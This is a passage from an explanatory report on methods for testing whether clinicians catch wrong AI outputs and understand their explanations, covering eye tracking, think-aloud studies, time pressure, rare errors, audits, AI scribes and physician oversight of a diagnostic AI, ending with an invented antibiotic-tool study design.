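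If clinicians miss wrong outputs and cannot say what would have changed the output, they need a better explanation or better training. If they miss wrong outputs but answer the questions well, they can read the explanation but are not using it, so redesigning the heatmap is unlikely to help. Some clinicians may catch wrong outputs but be unable to answer the questions, probably because they are relying on their own view of the patient.

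*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested whether explanations helped 85 clinical participants tell right AI advice on pneumonia from wrong. The advice came with no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation or both. Adding a few counterfactual questions at the end would show whether participants who accepted wrong advice could interpret the explanation.

Clinicians should normally make their decisions before answering questions about the basis, because the questions teach them to look at it. Evaluators can also use this effect to test for inattention by having a random half of the clinicians answer questions about other patients first. If that half then catches more wrong outputs, inattention was probably part of the problem.

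## What questionnaires, eye tracking and spoken reasoning can add

When clinicians accept a wrong output, they may have ignored the explanation, misread it, or understood it and trusted the output anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the decision alone, so they give clinicians questionnaires, ask them to think aloud, or record where they look and click. These methods can help explain a result, but none of them measures understanding directly.

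### Questionnaires

Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people, mostly with medical training, evaluated the explanations of a working AI system. The studies were most often designed to measure understanding (33 studies) and trust (about 30), while 11 measured satisfaction. Of the 33 studies of understanding, 17 relied only on participants' own reports of how well they understood, and only two tested understanding with a questionnaire.

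For example, an evaluation of CORONET, the hospital admission tool, used the statement "I understand when and why CORONET may provide the wrong recommendation". A clinician can agree and be mistaken, since people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Asking her to name the patients for whom the tool is likely to fail would test her understanding directly.

The review also shows that researchers define these terms inconsistently. One framework defines satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system, while another treats it as part of usability, along with usefulness and mental effort. In their review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define it as a feeling of fulfilment. They found only two studies of reliance, but they define reliance as willingness to hand decisions over to the machine and count changes of decision under another heading.

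Most of the studies used newly written questions, and almost none reused questions from earlier work. Only five of the 20 studies that measured mental effort used the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire for it. A usefulness score of 4 out of 5 in one study therefore can't be compared with a 3 in another. Many samples were also small, with 16 or fewer participants in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies.

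Trust ratings are also hard to interpret because more trust is not always better. Suppose heatmaps raise radiologists' average trust in the lung nodule software from 6 to 7 out of 10. If trust rises equally for right and wrong outputs, the heatmaps have only made the software more persuasive. If trust rises to 8 for right outputs and falls to 4 for wrong ones, the radiologists are telling them apart, though they may be doing so only from their own reading of the scans. Evaluators should therefore collect trust ratings for individual outputs and report separate averages for right and wrong ones.

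A high rating may also have little to do with the explanation. For the 14 critical care experts interviewed in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, trust also depended on the system's accuracy, how well it matched their own reasoning, and whether it fitted into their work.

Asking for ratings during the task can change how people perform. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes an experiment in which older adults rated their confidence after each item of a reasoning test. The ratings improved the scores of people who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of those who were not. The effect was weaker in a later experiment that replaced the word "confident" with "likely", and some other studies found no effect.

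Something similar may have happened in dermatology. In an earlier study, dermatologists diagnosed each lesion and also rated their confidence and trust, and explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, and explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 points. The researchers suggest the extra questions as one possible reason for the difference, along with the later study's more accurate AI and shorter explanations.

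Evaluators can avoid this problem by leaving general questions until the end and collecting ratings for individual outputs from only a random half of the clinicians. Questionnaires are still worth including because they can show that clinicians find a display confusing or wouldn't choose to use it, which matters to a hospital even if the display works well in a test.

### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, clinicians say what they are thinking while they work on a case. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 physicians in specialist training each made decisions about four patients while viewing various kinds of AI information on screen. The researchers recorded their speech and screens during video calls of 30 to 45 minutes.

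Spoken reasoning can provide evidence that decisions cannot. If a radiologist says she distrusts the score because the heatmap sits on a surgical clip, she has reviewed the score's basis. But if she doesn't mention the heatmap, she may still have used it. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* points out that people can only report thoughts they are paying attention to, and that physicians may say what they think a listening researcher wants to hear. A radiologist who recognises a benign nodule at a glance may therefore give reasons that played no part in her judgement.

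Double and Birney summarise a meta-analysis of 94 studies on whether thinking aloud changes performance. On average, simply voicing thoughts made no difference, but performance improved when researchers also asked people to explain their thinking. There were exceptions, such as an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on a reasoning test. Thinking aloud also often makes a task take longer, according to *General practitioners' reasoning when considering the diagnosis heart failure*.

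When clinicians think aloud, prompting them with "Please keep talking" is fairly safe, but asking "Why do you think the software gave this score?" may lead a clinician to study a heatmap she would otherwise have ignored. The study would then overestimate how many errors she catches at work. It is safest to have a separate group of clinicians think aloud and to exclude their decisions from the main result.

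Researchers can also ask clinicians to describe their reasoning after they finish a task. In *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning*, physicians described their thinking once they had finished answering exam questions, so that talking would not interfere with their answers. But people forget what they thought, or reconstruct it to fit the answer they gave. Playing back a recording of the screen may help them remember.

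Think-aloud studies are usually small because transcribing and sorting the remarks takes a lot of work. The one in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* had two participants. Two clinicians are enough to discover that a label is misleading, but not to estimate how many of their colleagues it would mislead.

### Gaze and click records

An eye tracker records *fixations*, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Researchers divide the display into areas, such as the scan, the score and the heatmap, and count the fixations in each area or the eye movements between areas. A radiologist who never looks at the heatmap can't have studied it, but one who looks at it for a long time may be checking it carefully or may be confused by it.

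The dermatologists in the melanoma study made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, averaging 19.6 versus 14.2 without explanations and 22.7 versus 16.7 with them. The researchers think disagreement led to deeper examination, but acknowledge that eye tracking cannot show why someone looked at something. Some of the difference may come from harder lesions, which cause both disagreement and longer looking.

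Fixation counts also depend on the equipment. When dermatologists agreed with the AI and were shown no explanation, a webcam recorded an average of 8.2 fixations and a dedicated eye tracker recorded 19.4. Counts are therefore comparable only when they come from the same kind of device.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that recorded both gaze and clicks. The 56 participants, nearly half of them medical students, looked for fluid around the lungs on 24 chest X-rays, and the AI's advice was wrong on six. Half of the participants could open a card that suggested which part of the X-ray to check and what signs to look for. The table shows the results when the advice was wrong.

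| Measure | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze movements between the advice and the X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.26 seconds | 5.12 seconds |
| Accepted the advice with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

Gaze movements rose by 41%, but the rejection rate rose by only about five percentage points, or nine more rejections in 168 decisions. Someone who saw only the gaze data would have expected a much larger improvement. Han and colleagues do not present the extra rejections as evidence of better diagnosis, and they state that gaze does not directly demonstrate comprehension.

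The click records are harder to interpret. A recorded check meant zooming in, inspecting part of the image or opening the card, but only half of the participants had a card. The published percentages also imply that participants rejected about a third of the wrong advice without a recorded check, presumably because they could see the problem without clicking.

The card also could not explain how an AI reached the advice, because the researchers had written the advice themselves. It helped participants check the diagnosis against the X-ray, but not review the basis of the advice.

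### The Imperial College simulation

The most realistic experiment with eye tracking took place in a simulated intensive care ward at Imperial College London. Its results are in two papers, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* and *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). The ward had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing a nurse.

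Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician:

1. assessed the patient and chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour;
2. rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior or second opinion;
3. saw the AI's recommended doses with four explanations on a large screen;
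4. said how far they agreed, then chose the doses again and answered the questions about confidence and a second opinion again;
5. said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The researchers invented all the recommendations. Each physician received four safe and two unsafe ones, always starting with a safe one. The explanations described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, its predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most influential inputs, and the three most influential cases from the training data.

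| Measure | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Fixations on the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Fixations on the explanations | 75 | 94 |

The first two rows cover all 38 physicians, and the last two cover the 19 who had usable eye-tracking data.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, a high discrimination of 54 percentage points. The abstract of the safety paper reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure also includes physicians who only asked for another opinion, so it isn't comparable with the 29%. Physicians had also wanted another opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of these requests had nothing to do with the error. The percentages imply that physicians stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations,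 asked for another opinion on seven more, and did neither for six.

The doses tell a less reassuring story. The researchers measured the AI's influence as:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)

If a physician first chose 0.2 units of noradrenaline, the AI recommended 0.6 and the physician settled on 0.3, the influence would be 0.25. Safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly on this measure. Physicians could therefore recognise a recommendation as dangerous and still move their own dose towards it. Those who moved their dose the most tended to ask for another opinion, which would have offered the patient some protection.

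In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to persuade the physician not to stop the AI. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe recommendation to go ahead.

### How the physicians caught the errors

Nagendran and colleagues found that physicians made 37% more fixations on the AI screen after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Almost all of the increase was in fixations on the recommendation itself, with no clear increase for the explanations. Physicians did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice.

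The most likely reason is that they did not need to. They had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could see at once that the AI's dose was far from their own. The 83% is good evidence that these physicians knew how to treat sepsis, but the gaze data suggest that most could reject unsafe advice without reviewing its basis.

The evidence that the physicians did not use the explanations is weaker. Fixations rose by 25%, from 75 to 94, but the increase was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the true difference between about 4 fewer fixations and 42 more, so physicians may have looked at the explanations about 50% more when the advice was unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to settle this. The 19 physicians with gaze data were also less experienced than the whole group, with 32%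 senior compared with 55% overall.

The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, which made the explanations less necessary. All four explanations also appeared together, so the study cannot show the effect of any one alone.

A more serious problem is that each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a physician who studied them closely would not have found a fault that appeared only with the unsafe dose. The simulation therefore cannot show whether physicians would have used an explanation that exposed the error. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a larger experiment with six groups, combining safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

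The physicians nevertheless rated the explanations 3.2 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4. These ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at the explanations, but with only 19 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

Physicians rated the explanation based on training cases the least useful, at 1.4, but it attracted the most gaze relative to its size on the screen. It also contained a lot of text, which takes longer to read than a chart. An evaluator who used gaze to measure usefulness would have ranked this explanation first.

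### Whether people read explanations at all

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, discovered the problem of unread explanations by accident. They asked members of the public to predict which university students would drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. Most also saw an explanation, presented as highlighted data, a bar chart or written text. The analysis covered 283 people.

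To identify careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The 87% probably overstates how often people skip explanations. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer, so they had little reason to read on. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. Final answers given within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, so the fast participants were not simply careless.

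Participants spent only about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, described the same habit, saying that if the AI's risk estimate matched their own impression, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation." One interview and a study of lay people do not show how common this is among clinicians, but the dermatologists' fixations fit the same pattern.

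Spending longer reading did not necessarily help either. Participants took about four times as long with the written explanations as with the suggestion alone. When participants with no experience of AI read the explanations and disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% if it was wrong. They were more easily persuaded but could hardly tell good advice from bad. These figures come from a small subgroup in an exploratory analysis, so they need confirmation, preferably with clinicians.

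### Combining these measures with behaviour

The main result of an evaluation should come from whether clinicians override wrong outputs, recognise an unsound basis and answer questions about the basis correctly. For example, an evaluator could include malignant nodules whose scores rest on a surgical clip, and ask radiologists whether the basis of each score is sound. Eye tracking, spoken reasoning and questionnaires can then help to explain the result.

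| Radiologists' answers | Other evidence | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most call the basis sound | They hardly look at the heatmap | They did not check |
| Most call the basis sound | They look at the heatmap and describe the clip as part of the nodule | They misread the scan or the heatmap |
| Most call the basis sound | They look at the heatmap and mention the clip, but say that the software must have its reasons | They deferred to the software |
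| Most call the basis unsound | They hardly look at the heatmap | Something else in the case gave the fault away, or the eye tracker failed |

The problems in the first three rows need different remedies. A more prominent heatmap might help radiologists who did not check, but would do little for those who saw the clip and deferred to the software anyway. The fourth row is a reason to re-examine the cases before attributing the result to the heatmap.

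Evaluators should choose the main behavioural measure before the study begins and keep to it. Otherwise, if an explanation did not help clinicians recognise errors, its developer could still report that clinicians looked at it for longer or found it useful. Such findings may explain why it failed, but they are not evidence that it worked.

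## Testing under real workload and time pressure

A radiologist who catches most wrong outputs in a quiet room may catch far fewer at work. She has less time for each output and sees many more of them, but only a few are wrong. Colleagues interrupt her, and over the months she gets used to the software. Evaluators can add these conditions to a study one at a time to see which ones lower the catch rate.

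### Limited reading time

The rationales in the radiology experiment with GPT-4 averaged 189 words. A clinician who reads 200 words a minute and sees 40 outputs a day would need 38 minutes a day just to read the rationales.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a time limit. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct one. The time limit did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger, because rushed experts relied more on the AI's estimate. The AI still improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm from the time limit, so average accuracy would have hidden the larger errors.

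The experts saw a number without an explanation, so the experiment leaves open whether rushed clinicians stop reading explanations.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, an experiment outside medicine, also found that people relied more on software under time pressure. When the software was wrong, their final answers were 44% less accurate than their first answers under high time pressure, and 31% less accurate under low time pressure. This difference was not statistically significant, but the software made only two errors in each condition, too few for a reliable comparison.

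Evaluators can set a realistic time limit by checking the software's logs for how long clinicians take to act on an output after opening it. Each clinician then judges cases with and without the limit, and with and without the explanation. If the explanation helps clinicians catch more errors only when time is unlimited, they can review the output but will rarely have time to at work. FDA's concern about time covers only urgent decisions, but a full clinic can leave just as little time for routine ones.

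### Rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared 50% of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal worklists of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 inserted mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

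Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They reported 20% of the healthy mammograms as abnormal in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic.

These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The threshold, c, differed more clearly. It was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which means that the radiologists required stronger evidence in the clinic before reporting a cancer. The settings also differed in ways other than the number of cancers, but the pattern matches the laboratory research.

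The radiologists were looking for cancers rather than AI errors, but people who check software that is usually right probably make the same adjustment. This is one reason to be cautious about the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying that study's figures directly to practice.

Evaluators could use Evans and colleagues' method to test how clinicians review AI outputs. The researchers gave each test case an invented name and number and kept it out of the official records. The radiologists had consented to the study but learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. Evaluators could insert invented patients whose AI outputs contain deliberate errors, but should never alter a real patient's output.

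A hospital that cannot do this can use a simulated worklist that mixes seeded errors with routine outputs. At an error rate of 1%, a worklist would need 2,000 outputs to include 20 errors, so most evaluators will have to use a higher rate. They could give one group a worklist with 5% errors and another group a worklist with 20%. If the second group catches a much larger share of its errors, the catch rate at work, where errors are rarer, is probably lower than in either group.

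### Long sessions, interruptions and growing familiarity

AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI rarely makes mistakes, and more prone to automation bias when their workload is high. The warning is based on research into automation in general, so evaluators still have to measure both effects for the clinical tool they are testing.

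To test for fatigue, evaluators can run a session as long as a normal shift and compare the share of seeded errors that clinicians catch in the first and last hours. Each error should appear early for some clinicians and late for others. Otherwise, clinicians may catch fewer errors in the last hour simply because those errors are harder.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how interruptions affect the review of AI outputs. In a random half of cases, a researcher could phone clinicians with an unrelated question just after they open the AI's explanation, and record whether they go back to it.

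Noticing a failure can make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent on tasks outside medicine. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The numbers are small, but evaluators should space seeded errors well apart, since a clinician who has just caught one may be unusually alert.

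Clinicians take months to become familiar with a tool, so evaluators could test the same clinicians before it arrives and again after one, six and twelve months, with new cases of equal difficulty each time. Each test should include some cases without AI, because clinicians may also lose skill. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues) cites a study of endoscopists who regularly used AI during colonoscopy. When they worked without it, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 6 percentage points lower. If clinicians catch fewer wrong outputs over the year but their accuracy without AI does not fall, they have probably become too trusting. If both fall, they may have lost some of the skill they need to recognise a wrong output.

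Ong and colleagues recommend simulated AI failures and unannounced breaks from AI, two methods taken from aviation. The breaks would measure how well clinicians perform without AI, and the simulated failures could measure how often they catch its errors. Strong and colleagues found that studies rarely mentioned loss of skill and had not systematically evaluated it over time, a gap such tests would fill.

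### How many clinician-weeks an audit needs

Once a tool is in use, evaluators can audit the outputs that clinicians accepted. If one output in 100 is wrong and a clinician sees 40 a day, she will see about two wrong outputs in a five-day week.

Fifty clinician-weeks of work include 10,000 AI outputs, about 100 of them wrong. If clinicians catch half of these errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the width of that interval would take 200 clinician-weeks. An audit can therefore assess a department, but it is hardly practical for an individual, who would need about a year to see 100 errors.

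Many hospitals will already have the override rate, because software can record it automatically. The table uses two invented departments, which each override 300 of 10,000 outputs, to show how little a hospital can learn from this rate.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 90 | 3 |
| Right outputs overridden | 210 | 297 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 97 |
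| Right outputs accepted | 9,690 | 9,603 |

Departments A and B each override 3% of outputs. Department A catches 90% of the errors, while Department B catches 3%, which is what it would catch by overriding outputs at random.

Auditors can tell the departments apart by checking all 300 overrides and a random 1,000 of the 9,700 accepted outputs. They would expect to find about one error in Department A's sample and ten in Department B's. With one error in the sample, Department A's true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 63% to nearly 100%. Seeded errors require much less checking because the evaluator already knows where they are.

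Ong and colleagues suggest monitoring how often clinicians and the AI agree to detect over-reliance. Rising agreement is a reason to look more closely, but it may only mean that the AI has improved. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement can also hide missed errors when AI models grade clinical notes. In its constructed example, a grader disagrees with clinicians on 10 of 100 notes, missing five unsafe ones and raising five false alarms. The grader catches 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them but none if there are only five, although agreement is 90% in both cases.

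They recommend that people review a random sample of the notes the grader did not flag, without knowing its verdict. People who audit clinicians' decisions should likewise not know whether the clinician accepted the AI's output, and they should judge the case before seeing what the AI recommended.

An audit like this measures missed errors. To learn whether clinicians understood the basis of an output, the hospital could have the software display a question, such as which input contributed most to the output, after a randomly selected 1% of decisions. A clinician with 40 outputs a day would get about two questions a week.

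### What studies of tools in use have measured

Several recent studies of tools in use concern AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from the conversation during a visit. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined three scribes and found at least one verified error in about a third of draft notes. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a linked patient record would have filled in, the share was 24.8%. These figures describe the drafts, so they do not show how many errors clinicians missed when signing.

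*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors and that physicians signed nearly 15% without edits. Its commentary warns that physicians are tempted to stop checking when notes are this accurate. The concern is reasonable, but an unedited note doesn't show that the physician failed to check it, since a careful reader of an accurate draft also has nothing to edit. Because the physicians did the rating, the results leave out any errors they overlooked.

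Surveys and user feedback also include only the errors that someone noticed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the British general practitioners who used scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. Pollet, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) studied safety problems that users had reported in a large US hospital system.

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should measure safety after signing, because staff and other AI tools may copy or summarise an error in a signed note. An evaluator could measure the catch rate directly by comparing the recording, the draft and the signed note, and counting how many of the draft's errors are gone from the signed note. If one draft in three contains an error, 300 drafts would supply about 100 faulty ones, whereas an error rate of 1% would require 10,000 outputs.

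Results from smaller or simulated studies vary widely. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty AI-drafted messages to patients. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, by contrast, five of six physicians removed the one invented item, which included a splint nobody had applied, and only the least experienced physician left it in.

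*For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing.

### Physicians overseeing a diagnostic AI

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) studied g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text without giving them individual medical advice. The system then drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan. A physician later reviews both drafts and decides whether to send the message.

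The study had three steps:

1. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For each scenario there was one interview with g-AMIE, one with an early-career physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant.
2. Twenty experienced primary care physicians, who did not know who had done the interview, reviewed the transcript, note and message. They could edit the text, then send the message or request a follow-up consultation.
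3. Nineteen other physicians rated the notes before and after editing, as well as the final decisions.

Reviewing one of g-AMIE's cases took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. The raters rated the combined work of interviewer and reviewer favourably in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 35.0% when an early-career physician had done the interview and 43.3% when a nurse practitioner or physician assistant had.

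The reviewing physicians seem to have added little to g-AMIE's diagnoses. Going by the percentages, their edits improved diagnostic quality in four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. The raters approved of the final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases and often thought the physician had not edited the note appropriately. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and raters may have had different ideas of what a good note is for, which could explain some of this.

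The physicians accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, some after editing. The leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 cases, so the physicians must have accepted the messages in at least seven of them. Some of those messages may still have recommended sensible next steps, but the acceptance rate does not measure how well the physicians caught errors.

Some evidence suggests that physicians checked the basis of the notes. They had the transcript beside each note, and Vedadi and colleagues report that the physicians were consistently able to correct invented or misremembered details. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and gave its supposed absence as a reason that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. Comparing the note with the transcript would expose that mistake.

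But the physicians also sometimes deleted g-AMIE's reasons for its diagnoses to shorten the notes. The edits cannot show whether the physicians read and judged these reasons first. A follow-up study could give physicians notes containing some reasons that the transcript contradicts, then ask them what each diagnosis was based on.

The study also did not reproduce a normal clinic, yet the physicians found reviewing demanding. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, the system behind g-AMIE, before real appointments. In 16 of 60 surveys, physicians said they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before seeing the patient, so a clear summary could not have helped them prepare.

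### Whether clinicians can be the safeguard

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, *The BMJ*, 2026) argues that clinicians are not a reliable failsafe. In its example, a doctor thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. Most reader studies leave out these consequences. An evaluator could include some of them by requiring the same written justification for an override that the hospital does.

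Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues call human oversight symbolic reassurance in *The Lancet*. They argue that clinicians' working constraints prevent meaningful scrutiny, and that AI can spread existing inequities on a huge scale, causing harm that an individual reviewer may not detect. They want to shift liability to the organisations that design and deploy the tools and to give communities the power to suspend harmful systems.

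Price (2025) says in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that doctors are poorly prepared for the responsibility current rules give them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he proposes that for as long as clinicians remain involved, hospitals should give them clear and limited roles. In the longer term, he proposes that developers test AI with minimal clinician oversight and that experts check random samples of its work after release. Price told the University of Michigan Law School that a tool meant to do an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer.

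According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, researchers at Duke and Erasmus MC, a Dutch hospital, think oversight can work under four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to build these conditions into every stage, from buying a tool to retiring it.

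The critics currently have the stronger case when errors are rare and clinicians are busy. The speech-recognition figures suggest that review can work when people can easily check an output against its source. Working out why a model gave a nodule a score of 87% is much harder.

A randomised trial could test the Duke and Erasmus position. Half of the clinicians would work as usual, and the other half would have training, two extra minutes per output, explicit permission to override and an easy way to do it. Both groups would see seeded errors at a realistic rate. If the first group caught 30% of the errors and the second caught 80%, the result would strongly support the four conditions. If both caught about 30%, it would support the view in the *BMJ* and *Lancet* papers that the role is unworkable, at least for that tool.

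Even the first result would not show whether the extra time is worthwhile. Two extra minutes for each of 40 outputs a day adds up to 400 minutes over a five-day week. If there are two errors a week, raising the catch rate by 50 percentage points means catching one more error for nearly seven hours of work. That may be worthwhile for a missed cancer, but few hospitals would spend that much time to catch a minor error.

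Price's proposal requires comparing the AI alone with clinicians who use it, on the same cases. If clinicians change right outputs to wrong ones as often as they correct wrong ones, minimal oversight would reduce accuracy little. The comparison should also weigh the severity of each error, because clinicians' oversight could be worth keeping if it catches a few fatal mistakes, even if their average accuracy is no better than the AI's.

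Addressing the concern about inequity raised in the *Lancet* paper requires audits broken down by patient group. A clinician who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that a tool is wrong twice as often for one group as for another. Even if clinicians caught 80% of errors in both groups, missed errors would still be twice as common in the first group.

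## A complete evaluation worked through with numbers

The following study and its results are invented. A hospital is considering a tool that recommends an antibiotic for patients with a suspected infection. The tool uses the patient record and lists the five inputs that most influenced each recommendation, with their values and dates.

According to the review *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, several similar tools look promising for antibiotic prescribing, but nobody has established that they benefit patients. In interviews for *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, clinicians accepted or rejected a pilot tool's advice largely according to how plausible it seemed. One called a suggested drug "very far-fetched" as a first choice. A clinician can judge plausibility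 by comparing the advice with her own choice, without any list of inputs, so the study has to show what the list adds.

### The claim and the three groups

The evaluators first write down the claim, which is that the list helps clinicians reject recommendations whose basis is unsound. Before recruiting anyone, they register what they expect if the claim is true. Clinicians who see the list should:

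- reject more recommendations when the list reveals a flaw, even if the drug happens to be right;
- reject about as many as before when the list does not reveal the flaw;
- reject no more of the sound recommendations;
- catch more of the revealed flaws than clinicians who see a sham list.

The evaluators randomly assign 60 hospital doctors to three groups of 20. All three groups see the same records and recommendations. One group sees nothing else, another also sees the real list, and the last also sees a sham list. To make a sham list, the evaluators take the input names from another patient's list and fill in the current patient's values. They check that no sham list shows the flaw.

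For each case, the doctor either follows the recommendation or rejects it, gives a reason, and decides without it. She always enters the drug and dose she would prescribe, because doctors can use advice without following it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians. Those who received a single recommended treatment chose one of the best treatments in 56.3% of decisions, although always following the recommendation would have produced only 31.8%. When the advice was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended amount of fluid with one step more or less of the drugs that raise blood pressure. Recording only acceptance and rejection would not have revealed this. The 56.3% figure does not show that the AI helped, because physicians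 without advice reached 47.1% and the difference was not statistically significant.

### The cases

Each doctor judges 24 cases in random order.

| Recommendation | Cases per doctor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right, sound basis | 12 | The drug will work, and the tool relied on a urine culture from last week |
| Right, unsound basis | 4 | The drug will work, but the tool relied on a urine culture from four years ago |
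| Wrong, flaw revealed | 4 | The drug will not work, and the tool relied on a urine culture from four years ago |
| Wrong, flaw hidden | 4 | The drug will not work, and the listed inputs are recent and relevant, but the tool underestimates resistance at this hospital |

A recommendation is right if a culture taken on admission later shows that the drug works against the patient's bacteria, and two infection specialists consider the drug suitable. The doctors do not see the result of this culture, because it would normally arrive after they had prescribed. The evaluators delete the old culture from the record and run the tool again to confirm that the recommendation depended on that culture.

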